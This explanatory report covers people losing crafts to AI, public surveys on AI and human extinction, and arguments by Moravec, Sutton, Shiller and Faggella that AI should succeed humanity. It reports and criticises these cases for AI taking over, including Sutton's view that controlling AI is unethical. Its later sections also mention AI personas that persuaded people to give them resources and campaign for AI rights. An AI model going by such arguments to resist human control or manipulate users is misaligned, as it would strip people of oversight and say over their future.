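Unpaid hobbyists can also lose a craft to machines. One example is decompiling video games, which means reconstructing a game's source code from the finished product. In the strictest form, the new code must compile to exactly the same machine code as the original, and a game of moderate size used to take a group of volunteers years. The website decomp.dev, which began in 2024, showed each project's progress as a percentage. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the site's administrator, known as Encounter, announced on October 15, 2026, that it was shutting down because AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation". Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* specifies that the closure applied to the public index and leaderboard.

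Encounter says AI speeds up decompilation significantly when people guide it well, but objects to what happened to the hobby. Some people copied unfinished projects, had AI "finish" them and gave little or nothing back. Others raced to release versions that barely worked. Watching the percentages rise had been fun "when every fraction of a percent took real human effort", but now people were spending money on AI just to push the number up.

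A team's percentage was a sign of skill and patience only while it was hard to raise. Once anyone with an AI subscription could raise it, outsiders could learn little about the team from a high score. Wilton's yardstick for mathematicians has the same weakness. In both cases people can still do the work by hand, but outsiders can no longer tell from the result how much skill and patience it took.

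People's behavior also contributed to the site's closure. A site that accepted only handmade projects might have survived, and some projects did avoid AI for legal or ethical reasons. Encounter rejected a ban on AI-assisted projects because their standards varied and one hobbyist shouldn't have to decide which ones deserved a place.

Plenty of people also gained. Archivists want to recover lost code, speedrunners search it for glitches, and other fans use it to modify games or run them on new machines. AI gives all of them what they want sooner. The people who decompiled games for the challenge lost out. Among professional programmers, the loss of craft is harder to separate from the loss of income. Koebler reports that software developers feel malaise at the speed of AI progress, but that they and small software businesses also see job opportunities dwindling.

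### Relief and new ambitions

Some mathematicians were thrilled from the start, and others came to be. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human who had achieved OpenAI's result on the Riemann hypothesis would have won an instant Fields Medal. Roman Sauer found one of his favorite tricks, from a branch of mathematics called ergodic theory, in the AI's solutions to two completely different problems. He was stunned, and concluded that mathematicians should radically expand their idea of what they do. He warned that if they retreated to whatever still seemed human, as people do in the "AI effect", their role would keep shrinking.

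Another reason for optimism is that proving theorems may never have been the main purpose of mathematics. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that the anxiety is about "the wrong loss", because theorems and proofs are a residue of mathematical work and its real product is human understanding. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, also sees human understanding as the goal of research. In *End of Civilization News*, he compares mathematical ideas to children that need years of nurturing, and says that he thinks about his own ideas without using AI. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Terence Tao expects mathematicians to have a lasting role in deciding which results matter, how to present them and what research should aim for.

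Moshkovitz has already taken on such a role. She spent the weeks after the release studying the proof with other experts and an OpenAI model, and in November she explained it in a three-hour lecture to nearly 200 people. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) thinks she probably now understands it as well as anyone. Giovanni Mongardi described such a future with more dread, imagining his colleagues as priests of a "Machine-God" who interpret its pronouncements for everyone else.

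Moshkovitz would find more comfort in Collas's argument than Chu would. People who want to understand theorems still can, and now have far more to choose from, but those who wanted to be the first to find them cannot. Interpreting proofs may not stay a human job either, since a machine that can find a proof may in time explain it better than any professor. People would then study mathematics only because they wanted to. The people Understanding AI interviewed thought that this reason would survive, and that AI doesn't change why someone might want to do mathematics.

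In November, an AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson was awestruck and satisfied to have been right, but tired of wonders arriving faster than anyone could digest them. He was also disappointed that humans hadn't found a proof first. He thought they very likely would have, given some more years. He didn't say he had wanted to find it himself. His disappointment was on behalf of people in general, so higher pay for mathematicians would not relieve it.

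Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* compares mathematicians to other people whom machines have overtaken, including the chess champion Garry Kasparov, the Go champion Lee Sedol and the writer's great-uncle, a "human calculator" who could multiply large numbers in his head faster than others could on a hand calculator. Employers once valued that skill highly, but now it is a curiosity. The comparison with chess may be too hopeful for mathematics, because people can still play new games against each other after a computer beats the world champion, but a theorem can be proved for the first time only once. Kirwin Hampshire, a mathematician in despair at that summer's AI results, asked whether authors would go on writing if the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book, really existed.

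Some of the satisfactions of work would surely survive in a world where machines did everything necessary, because they don't depend on anyone needing the result. People can enjoy writing a sentence that already exists somewhere, and a grandmother can enjoy knitting a sweater for a child who already has several. But people would lose the satisfactions of being needed and of finding what nobody had found before. A translator kept on full salary could still translate poems for pleasure, perhaps better than she ever did under a deadline, though nobody would be waiting for them.

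## What the public thinks of being surpassed, replaced or ended

The mathematicians who wrote in after OpenAI's release had lost something specific, but most people haven't, at least not yet. Surveys can show how many people mind the thought of machines surpassing humans, making decisions for them or outliving them, but the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

### Forbidden boundaries and broken limits

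*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults conducted in October 2025. Some of the questions cover concerns similar to the worries about human identity that psychologists study in the laboratory.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not | 64.4% | 16.9% | 18.6% |
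| AI will cross boundaries that should never be crossed | 59.4% | 21.7% | 18.9% |
| AI will allow humanity to push beyond its current limits | 65.9% | 20.5% | 13.6% |
| Creating AI is wrong, regardless of the potential benefits | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
| Given the potential benefits, not creating AI would be irresponsible | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |

The public's answers seem contradictory, since most people expect AI to cross forbidden boundaries but only about a quarter call it wrong to create. This is partly because different people agreed with different statements, but the percentages are too high for that to explain everything. At least a quarter of respondents must have agreed both that AI will cross boundaries and that it will push humanity past its limits, because the two figures add up to 125 percent. By similar arithmetic, about a third or more expected AI to cross forbidden boundaries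 but did not agree that creating it was wrong.

Those people needn't be confused. The first three statements are mainly forecasts, while the fourth is a judgment of the whole technology. Someone can expect cars to kill thousands of people every year without thinking it was wrong to invent them. Crossing a boundary and passing a limit may even be the same event. For someone who thinks nobody should live to 200, a treatment that let people live that long would be both.

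The respondents had also just read a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars and music recommendation apps, and few people would call a music app wrong regardless of its benefits. Only 24 percent agreed that creating AI is "a matter of right and wrong", and 39 percent disagreed.

The 64.4 percent figure may overstate concern about identity. Someone who says that AI makes it too difficult to tell what is human may feel that people are losing what sets them apart, or may just have been fooled by a fake video.

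### Machines that know more and decide more

In a YouGov survey of 2,177 adult US citizens in February and March 2026, 19 percent said that some technology was already more intelligent than people, and another 46 percent thought this was likely to happen eventually. Forty-one percent were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, including 14 percent who were very concerned. So at least about 24 percent thought that machines had surpassed human intelligence or probably would, but did not say they were worried about extinction. Far more people worried about technology's effect on misinformation (84 percent) and government surveillance (76 percent).

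For many Americans, being surpassed by AI may still be abstract. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Americans continue to think that AI does worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving and giving medical advice. They have become more likely to say that AI does some of these tasks about as well as a person, but hardly any more likely to say it does them better.

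More Americans now feel knowledgeable about AI, but they don't view it more favorably. Gallup found that 70 percent consider themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about it, up from 64 percent in 2024. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, which is about where it stood in 2023. Among adults aged 18 to 29, however, that share is well above its 2023 level, at 47 percent compared with 30 percent.

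TechSpot's *Pew survey* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026. So far, this trend runs against the expectation that the discomfort will disappear as people get used to AI, although five years is a short time and much of the worry is about jobs.

People are especially reluctant to let AI make important decisions. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports the results of a Rutgers survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Around half didn't want AI used in these decisions at all. Most of those surveyed (72 percent) had used a major AI tool. Daily users were about as likely as everyone else to say they were worried about AI,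 at 48 percent.

By contrast, a poll by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, found that 41 percent of young adults favored AI systems in government policymaking, according to 660 AM The Answer's *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds*. Donald Kendal of the institute took this as a sign of an "AI strong man mentality" among people disillusioned with existing institutions. The two results may be compatible, because someone can want AI to help make policy without wanting it to decide unsupervised. If Kendal is right, though, the age group whose opinion of AI has fallen furthest in Gallup's surveys also contains many people willing to be governed by it, possibly because they think even less of politicians.

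### Objections to superhuman AI

Bryson Gillette's survey *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) more directly addresses a future in which machines surpass people. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it, published the survey. In it, 2,000 American adults read a description of "Superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best human performance at almost every mental task. About 64 percent thought that companies should never develop it or should do so only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe, including 30 percent who said never.

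They also judged whether various risks were good reasons not to develop it. The pollsters grouped people by how well they knew what AI could already do.

| Good reason not to develop superhuman AI | Everyone | High knowledge | Moderate knowledge | Low knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 65% | 49% |
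| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | 66% | 61% | 50% |

Respondents said whether each risk was a good reason, not how strong a reason it was. Someone who thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than losing control of decisions could still give the same answer to both. So these figures don't show that people object to losing their role almost as much as to dying out.

Some people may also have misunderstood the question. About 23 percent called the extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them presumably thought extinction too far-fetched to consider, but others may have seen "extinction" beside the word "bad" and agreed that extinction would be bad. People who knew more about AI distinguished more between the risks, with a gap of 13 points between extinction and changed values, while those who knew least hardly distinguished between them.

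People were asked about possible benefits of superhuman AI, including some changes to human nature. The least popular benefit was "expanding human capabilities and consciousness", which 53 percent called a good reason to develop such AI, compared with 58 percent for ending disease, aging and death and 67 percent for solving all major scientific challenges. Most people therefore saw some fundamental change as a benefit, as long as it happened to humans.

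The institute has an interest in finding opposition, and respondents read that many researchers thought expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. But the description they read also mentioned enormous benefits. The Rutgers survey, which had a different sponsor and different questions, also found people unwilling to put AI in charge.

### Attitudes outside the United States

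Attitudes elsewhere seem less negative, at least toward AI products. In a survey of many countries reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59 percent of people thought in 2025 that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent in 2024.

British attitudes look closer to American ones. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* reports an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people, in which 24 percent agreed that AI was positive for humanity and 41 percent said they were afraid of it. Nearly half would rather avoid AI-based technologies, though 43 percent expected to use them.

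These surveys don't show that the British are more hostile to AI than the world average, because their questions differed. A tourist may be grateful for an app that translates menus and still think that AI is bad for humanity. The British question about humanity is closer to the subject of succession, and people in other countries might be much less enthusiastic if they were asked it.

### Whether people value humanity's continuation

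Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years. In the United States, 69 percent of one sample of 185 people and 66 percent of another sample of 251 said it would be bad, as did 70 percent of 143 people in China. Between 6 and 10 percent of each sample said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

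Most of those surveyed imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone with a great deal of suffering, so their answers don't show whether they wanted humanity to continue or only dreaded the deaths. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment that separates the two. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tried a version of it on members of the public and students in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, as part of research with about 2,500 people.

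Participants first ranked three outcomes from best to worst:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 100 percent of the world's population.

People who ranked no catastrophe as best, 80 percent of people dying as worse, and everyone dying as worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. If only deaths matter, the first difference is four times as large as the second. A person who chooses the second must care about something besides deaths, such as what the survivors and their descendants would have gone on to do. Parfit thought the second difference was greater but predicted that most people would disagree.

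He was right about most people, but changing the scenario changed their answers substantially. In one version, the victims were zebras instead of humans. In another, the catastrophe made 80 or 100 percent of people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read the original outcomes with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, since humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. In the "utopia" version, survivors would go on to have a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way, with no war, crime or depression.

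The researchers also tested 71 people who thought the most important cause was reducing the risk of human extinction. The table shows how many people in each group thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was worse than the step from 0 to 80 percent.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.5% | 18.8% | 36.9% | 85.7% |
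| Zebras | 44.3% | 34.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterilization | 46.6% | 28.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50.3% | 39.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Utopia | 76.7% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 94.6% |

Schubert and colleagues infer that people feel strongly for the victims, so they focus on the immediate harm and forget about the long term. The zebra result supports this, since most people feel less for an individual zebra than for a person and may find it easier to think about the species. The sterilization result is less clear. The figure rose sharply in Britain, but in America it was not statistically different from the figure for the original version. Sterilization also harms people alive now, especially those who want children, so this version did not remove the immediate harm.

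The reminder had a large effect even though it told people almost nothing new, since anyone can work out that humanity has no future if everyone is dead. Many participants seemed to care about that future once they thought about it, but a majority of the Americans and about half of the British still considered the first difference greater.

Only the promise of a wonderful future persuaded clear majorities of the public. If people valued the human species for its own sake, however its members fared, they shouldn't have needed to hear that war and sadness would end, so they seem to value humanity's continuation largely for the good lives it would contain. But participants who read the utopia version also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, so some may have been responding to that loss instead of to the happiness.

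Coleman and colleagues found more evidence that people think extinction is bad for reasons besides the deaths it would cause. The reasons their participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those dying. Participants considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they still thought a painless one would be bad.

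People's attitudes to AI successors depend on which of these reasons they hold. Someone who wants the future to contain good lives might be satisfied with a happy machine civilization. Someone who regrets the loss of human progress might accept machines that preserved and added to it. A duty to future generations could extend to machines if machines can be someone's descendants, and could count against them if not. None of the versions described humanity dying out and leaving something good behind.

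The experiment asked its second question only of participants who ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst. In the original version, this excluded 17 percent of the British participants, 12 percent of the Americans and 34 percent of the Oxford students. Some of them had probably misread the instructions, but others may have thought that the world would be better off without people.

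### Opinions formed on the spot

A one-paragraph reminder wouldn't change a settled view about extinction. In a blog post about the experiments, also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert suggests that the public's views may be "relatively unstable". He thinks small changes in wording may matter especially here, partly because the questions are difficult and most people haven't thought much about them.

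Coleman and colleagues found that Americans gave less priority to reducing the risk of extinction when they had to compare it with other issues. When asked whether it should be the very highest priority of governments and society, 63 percent agreed. When another group ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only better transportation and fewer car crashes.

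Poll results differ even more on questions about conscious machines. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) cites two polls from 2023, one in which 5 percent of people believed that some existing AIs were sentient and another in which 19 percent did. Support for banning such machines varies as widely. Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety* reports that in 2023, 69 percent of American adults supported a ban on developing sentient AI. But *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults, 31 percent agreed with a government ban on AI with "subjective experience" and 41 percent disagreed.

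It is unlikely that half of the supporters of a ban changed their minds in a year. "Sentient AI" may remind people of murderous robots in films, while "subjective experience" sounds academic. The counting method may also matter, since in a supplementary survey the Sentience Institute left people without an opinion out of its percentages on statements like this one. Its precautions against answers made up on the spot included asking people whether they had heard of Talos Systems, an AI company that doesn't exist, to check how reliably they reported what they knew.

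Survey wording can also make people sound calm. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a study in which most participants disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world". Someone could think a takeover is quite possible and still disagree because they don't spend much time worrying about it.

Surveys are more informative when different questions lead to the same answer. Americans' reluctance to let AI make important decisions alone and their growing concern are fairly consistent across questions, but the exact share of people who would ban conscious machines is not.

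### The missing question about a good successor

Nobody appears to have published a survey of the public or AI researchers on whether it would be acceptable for AI to succeed humanity peacefully. Nobody seems to have asked people whether they would give way to a morally better successor, either.

The nearest question is in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), which asked 1,099 American adults whether a universe with humans or one without them would be better. The question came from a tweet by the writer Hank Green. Respondents weren't told what else the universe without humans would contain, so one person might imagine thriving forests, another bare rock and a third a civilization of machines. The same researchers found general opposition to uploading human minds into computers, but opponents may be objecting to what would happen to them or their families rather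 than to a different population taking over.

Dreksler and colleagues surveyed the public and 582 AI researchers about AI with subjective experience. Their results bear on the moral side of the question, because a successor that was better than people in any deep sense would probably have to be able to feel something. When asked whether developers should never choose to build such AI, 41 percent of the public agreed and 31 percent disagreed, compared with 17 percent and 59 percent of the researchers. Neither group reached a consensus on whether such systems would behave more morally toward humanity. Both gave little support to granting them autonomy or political rights, which a successor would presumably have.

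So the people who publish AI research are much more willing than the public to see machines with feelings created, but that doesn't mean they want those machines to replace humanity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 57 percent of whom agreed that some present or future AIs may have a welfare that people should care about. Field based the survey's nine statements on the main objections experts had raised in earlier interviews about AI risk. None of the statements says that replacement by AI would be fine, so that view was probably not among the most common objections.

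The best-known survey of AI researchers asked 2,778 of them about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. The widely reported answer was 5 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased toward alarm. One possible source of bias is that worried people are keener to take part. AI Impacts, which runs this series of surveys, addresses this concern for one of them in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, explaining that researchers signed up for questions about progress in their field and learned of the extinction question only after starting.

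The question has a more basic problem that better recruitment wouldn't fix, which is that it combines human extinction with a change in humanity's role. A researcher who expects people to live comfortably under machine rule has to decide whether that counts as "severe disempowerment". Respondents also estimate only how likely the outcome is, so two researchers can both answer 5 percent even if one dreads it and the other would welcome it.

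Survey questions about danger don't show whether people would accept a successor, because fear depends on how likely people think an outcome is as well as how bad they think it would be. When YouGov asks how concerned people are that technology will end the human race, those who think it impossible and those who would welcome it can both answer "not at all". Someone who would happily give way to kind and wise machines may be very concerned because they expect the actual machines to be neither. Many people who support superhuman AI under human control would presumably refuse any successor, since a successor in charge of the world would not be under that control.

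Researchers may also choose categories that assume how people feel about being succeeded by AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the arguments people make about AI risk and places the argument that AI will become a "successor species" on the pessimistic side. Most people who make this argument probably are pessimistic, but the category would not fit someone who welcomed the same forecast.

A better survey could add three outcomes to Parfit's three. In the first, everyone alive lives a full and healthy life, people freely choose to have no more children, and nothing follows them. In the second, humanity ends the same way, but conscious machines carry on, leading good lives and looking after what people made. Comparing responses to these two would show how much people think a good successor makes up for the end of humanity. In the third, later generations of humans live equally good lives in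 place of the machines. Comparing this with the second would show whether people still prefer their own kind when nobody dies early and the future is just as happy.

Even then, many people might not accept the description, as happened with the humanlike robots in the pharmacy experiments. Someone who is told about "conscious machines leading good lives" but imagines "machines that only seem conscious" is judging a future with no conscious beings in it. Researchers would need to ask participants what they had imagined, as well as what they thought of it. They could also ask the people who call human extinction good what, if anything, they hope will come afterward.

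## People who welcome AI successors, and why

A few people have explained at length what they hope will come after humanity. Most of them build AI systems or write about them. Their hopes and reasons differ, so an objection that refutes one version of successionism may not apply to another.

### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave machine successors a friendly name in the title of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. He pictured a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been usurped by its "own artificial progeny". He saw this as a continuation of human history, because people inherit knowledge as well as genes, and knowledge passes down through brains, libraries and computers. This cultural inheritance still needs people to maintain it, but it relies on machines more each year. He argued that once machines can repair, copy and improve themselves, culture can go on evolving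 without human bodies or DNA.

Moravec felt little loyalty to DNA. When someone dies, their genes usually live on in relatives, but much of what they worked to learn is lost. In Platt's 1990s profile, *Superhumanism*, he complained that people live just long enough to start figuring things out before their brains deteriorate. He wanted living people to be able to join the machines. In one of his scenarios, a robot surgeon removes a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, simulating every neuron, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

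Moravec told Platt that by around 2040 robots would do every job better than people. Governments would tax the robot-run companies and pay everyone a pension from birth. This would be a comfortable change in people's role. The change in kind would come later, after a company that had moved its research into space went bankrupt and left its machines there unsupervised. Those machines would compete for materials and sunlight and evolve into what he called "superintelligent wildlife".

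The family metaphor fits this part of the story less well. The first robots would learn everything they knew from people and imitate human goals, much as children do. But the machines that inherited the solar system would have won a long competition, possibly without keeping anything people had taught them. Parents who take comfort in their children's future usually hope that something of the family will survive in it. Moravec conceded that the system of robot companies was unstable and that everything would depend on how people created it.

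Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. But people can want mind children without wanting them to replace anyone. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making such beings could give people's lives more meaning, partly because humanlike lives would continue in the universe after their makers died. That reason applies equally if there are also human children.

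### Sutton's claim that nobody can stop it

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and reward. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable:

1. Humanity has no dominant government or organization, and no consensus about how to run the world.
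2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are open to doubt. Countries that disagreed about how to run the world still agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so a lack of consensus doesn't make a technology unstoppable, though AI is far more profitable than those chemicals were. And the most intelligent people don't run most countries, although a superintelligence's intellectual advantage over a president would presumably be much larger than a professor's.

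Even if every step holds, Sutton has shown only that succession will happen, which someone could accept in despair. He gives separate reasons for welcoming it. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, he says, and succeeding would be a great achievement. He also asks people to take "the point of view of the universe". Until now, most of the interesting things in it have been replicators, such as plants and people, which can make more of themselves without understanding how they work. AI begins an "age of design", in which minds that understand intelligence deliberately build new ones. Sutton counts this as one of the universe's four great stages, along with the appearance of stars, planets and life. In *The future of AI*, the summary of a talk, he recommends embracing it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

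Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to celebrate or as strangers who horrify them. He then wondered how a view people hold so strongly could be a choice. Bernal noticed in 1929 that the same events fit both descriptions, but Sutton encourages people to see AIs as offspring.

Patel didn't think kinship was much of a reason to welcome successors. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and that nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. He also said that a Russian who was fed up with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over what happens, that the present situation is "pretty bad", and that being here first shouldn't make humans feel entitled to control the future.

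He did agree that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his position, because if nobody can stop succession, the people who don't want it will get it anyway. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that he has also said the machines may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. Perhaps he means that individuals should be free to refuse augmentation. That would protect their choices about their own bodies but give them no say over who runs the world.

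Sutton also has a moral objection to keeping AI under control. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Someone could accept this argument and conclude that nobody should build such systems.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes no claim that succession is inevitable. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people ought to choose it. His argument has five main premises:

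1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings, such as cruelty, bias and the decay of old age.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
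4. Resources are finite, and artificial beings could get better lives out of them than humans can.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, for instance by having fewer children in each generation.

Shiller concludes that once such beings are possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them.

The moral argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Suppose a country gets rich by ruining the climate of the year 2200. Its policy also affects who meets whom and which children they have, so the people alive in 2200 wouldn't have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, they can't complain that the policy left them worse off. Most people still think the policy would be wrong. Since the wrong can't lie in harming particular individuals, Shiller thinks it must lie in choosing a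 future with less well-being over one with more. If that choice is wrong when the present generation gains a little from it, he sees no good reason to excuse people who turn down a far better future to avoid a small sacrifice. He thinks it makes no moral difference that the inhabitants of the better future would be made of silicon.

His thesis is milder than it sounds. He rules out forcing anyone to step aside, doesn't ask anyone to die early, and wouldn't bar people from having children. He leaves open whether stepping aside is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing" to do, and he would allow small communities of humans to remain for diversity. But he goes further than most successionists in a footnote, where he says it is about as plausible that all animal life on Earth should make way too.

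Shiller answers the objection that struggle gives life meaning by arguing that designers could give artificial people exactly the right amount of it, including gambling problems or neurotic love lives if those really made existence richer. It would be a remarkable coincidence, on this view, if humans already had the ideal amount of struggle. Others suggest using technology to perfect humans, but Shiller thinks it would probably be easier to start from scratch and notes that perfected humans would still need farmland.

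The argument is weakest on how much people would sacrifice. The Future Beneficence Principle applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small, and Shiller measures it mainly by how the last humans would feel. He says they needn't be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. But a woman who wants grandchildren loses something important if there are none, however pleasant her old age is. Many of the people Coleman and colleagues surveyed thought even a painless extinction would be bad. Shiller compares such attachments to bias in favor of one's own race or sex. If he is wrong about that, the sacrifice may be too large for his principle to apply.

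Shiller accepts that a skeptic may treat the conclusion as a reason to reject one of the premises. The skeptic could deny that anyone can make or recognize artificial minds, claim that humans have irreplaceable value, or argue that people owe little to future generations. He thinks the first objection is reasonable but precarious, because someone who relies on it has no answer ready if it turns out that machines can be conscious.

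### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts a podcast about "posthuman" futures, wants humanity to hand control only to the right kind of machine. His "worthy successor" would be so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide where life goes next, according to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He thinks consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it like a torch that something else might carry further. David Shapiro, a writer who used to share this outlook, describes its mystical side in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). He says Faggella talks about "potentia", roughly the spark of life, and thinks people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

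These conditions exclude some successors that a believer in cosmic progress might have to accept. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* describes an AI that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It would hardly be a worthy successor, since it has no consciousness, makes no art and does science only to make more paperclips.

Faggella's test is less useful for more persuasive machines. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He says some ChatGPT 4o personas have already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. An AI that was much better at this could make nearly everyone glad to hand over the world, whether or not it deserved it. People would need to judge its worth by something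 other than their feelings about it.

Faggella has held symposiums on the idea, including one in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge and another in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended the New York event and wrote about it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience they could tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions", and they applauded loudly.

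One speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, openly disagreed and said he wanted AI to be a tool that allowed humans to flourish. Faggella told him he was brave to come, since he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him.

The other guests also disagreed among themselves. A biologist told Samuel afterward that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be okay if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Some guests were transhumanists who wanted some version of humanity to continue.

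Faggella also hosts people who reject the idea of replacement. One guest on his podcast, The Trajectory, thought the worthy successor should be a wiser civilization, with AI tools helping people think more clearly. Carson would probably not object to such a successor.

Torres separates people who want posthumans to live alongside ordinary humans from people who want posthumans to replace them, and doubts that the first group can get what it wants. Torres argues that once posthumans run the world, ordinary humans will be useless to them but will still take up land and energy. This may be too pessimistic, since people set aside land for wolves without needing them to be useful, though wolves have disappeared from most places where people wanted the land for something else.

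### How common the view is in AI companies

In the best-known story about successionism among the industry's leaders, Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist". According to Vox, the exchange took place in 2015, and Page thought people should let digital minds take over, while Musk disagreed. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them arguing at a party, described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and Musk has told the story himself. Neither account comes from Page. "Substratist" would be closer to what Page meant than "speciesist", because he objected to ranking minds by whether they run on carbon or silicon.

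Eleven years later, Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a success for a "biological bootloader". Sam Altman had used the same metaphor in 2017 for a fate he hoped to avoid. According to The Nation, he wrote that people could either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. He has since said that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", rather than entities to replace them. Striking quotations are a poor way to count successionists, since two executives can use the same phrase to mean opposite things.

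Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Her evidence is that the New York symposium drew people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US AI policy. She also points to support for effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement founded in 2022 by the physicist Guillaume Verdon. He thinks the universe tends toward ever more intelligent systems and that people should help this along by developing AI as fast as possible. Verdon has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", Altman once told Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", and Garry Tan of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator invested in Verdon's company.

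This shows that some influential people like e/acc, but many of them may like it because it favors moving fast. Altman's remark is a boast about going fast and has nothing to do with who should inherit the Earth. Going to a symposium doesn't prove agreement, as Carson showed. Because Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, nobody can check how seriously the researcher on the balcony meant what he said.

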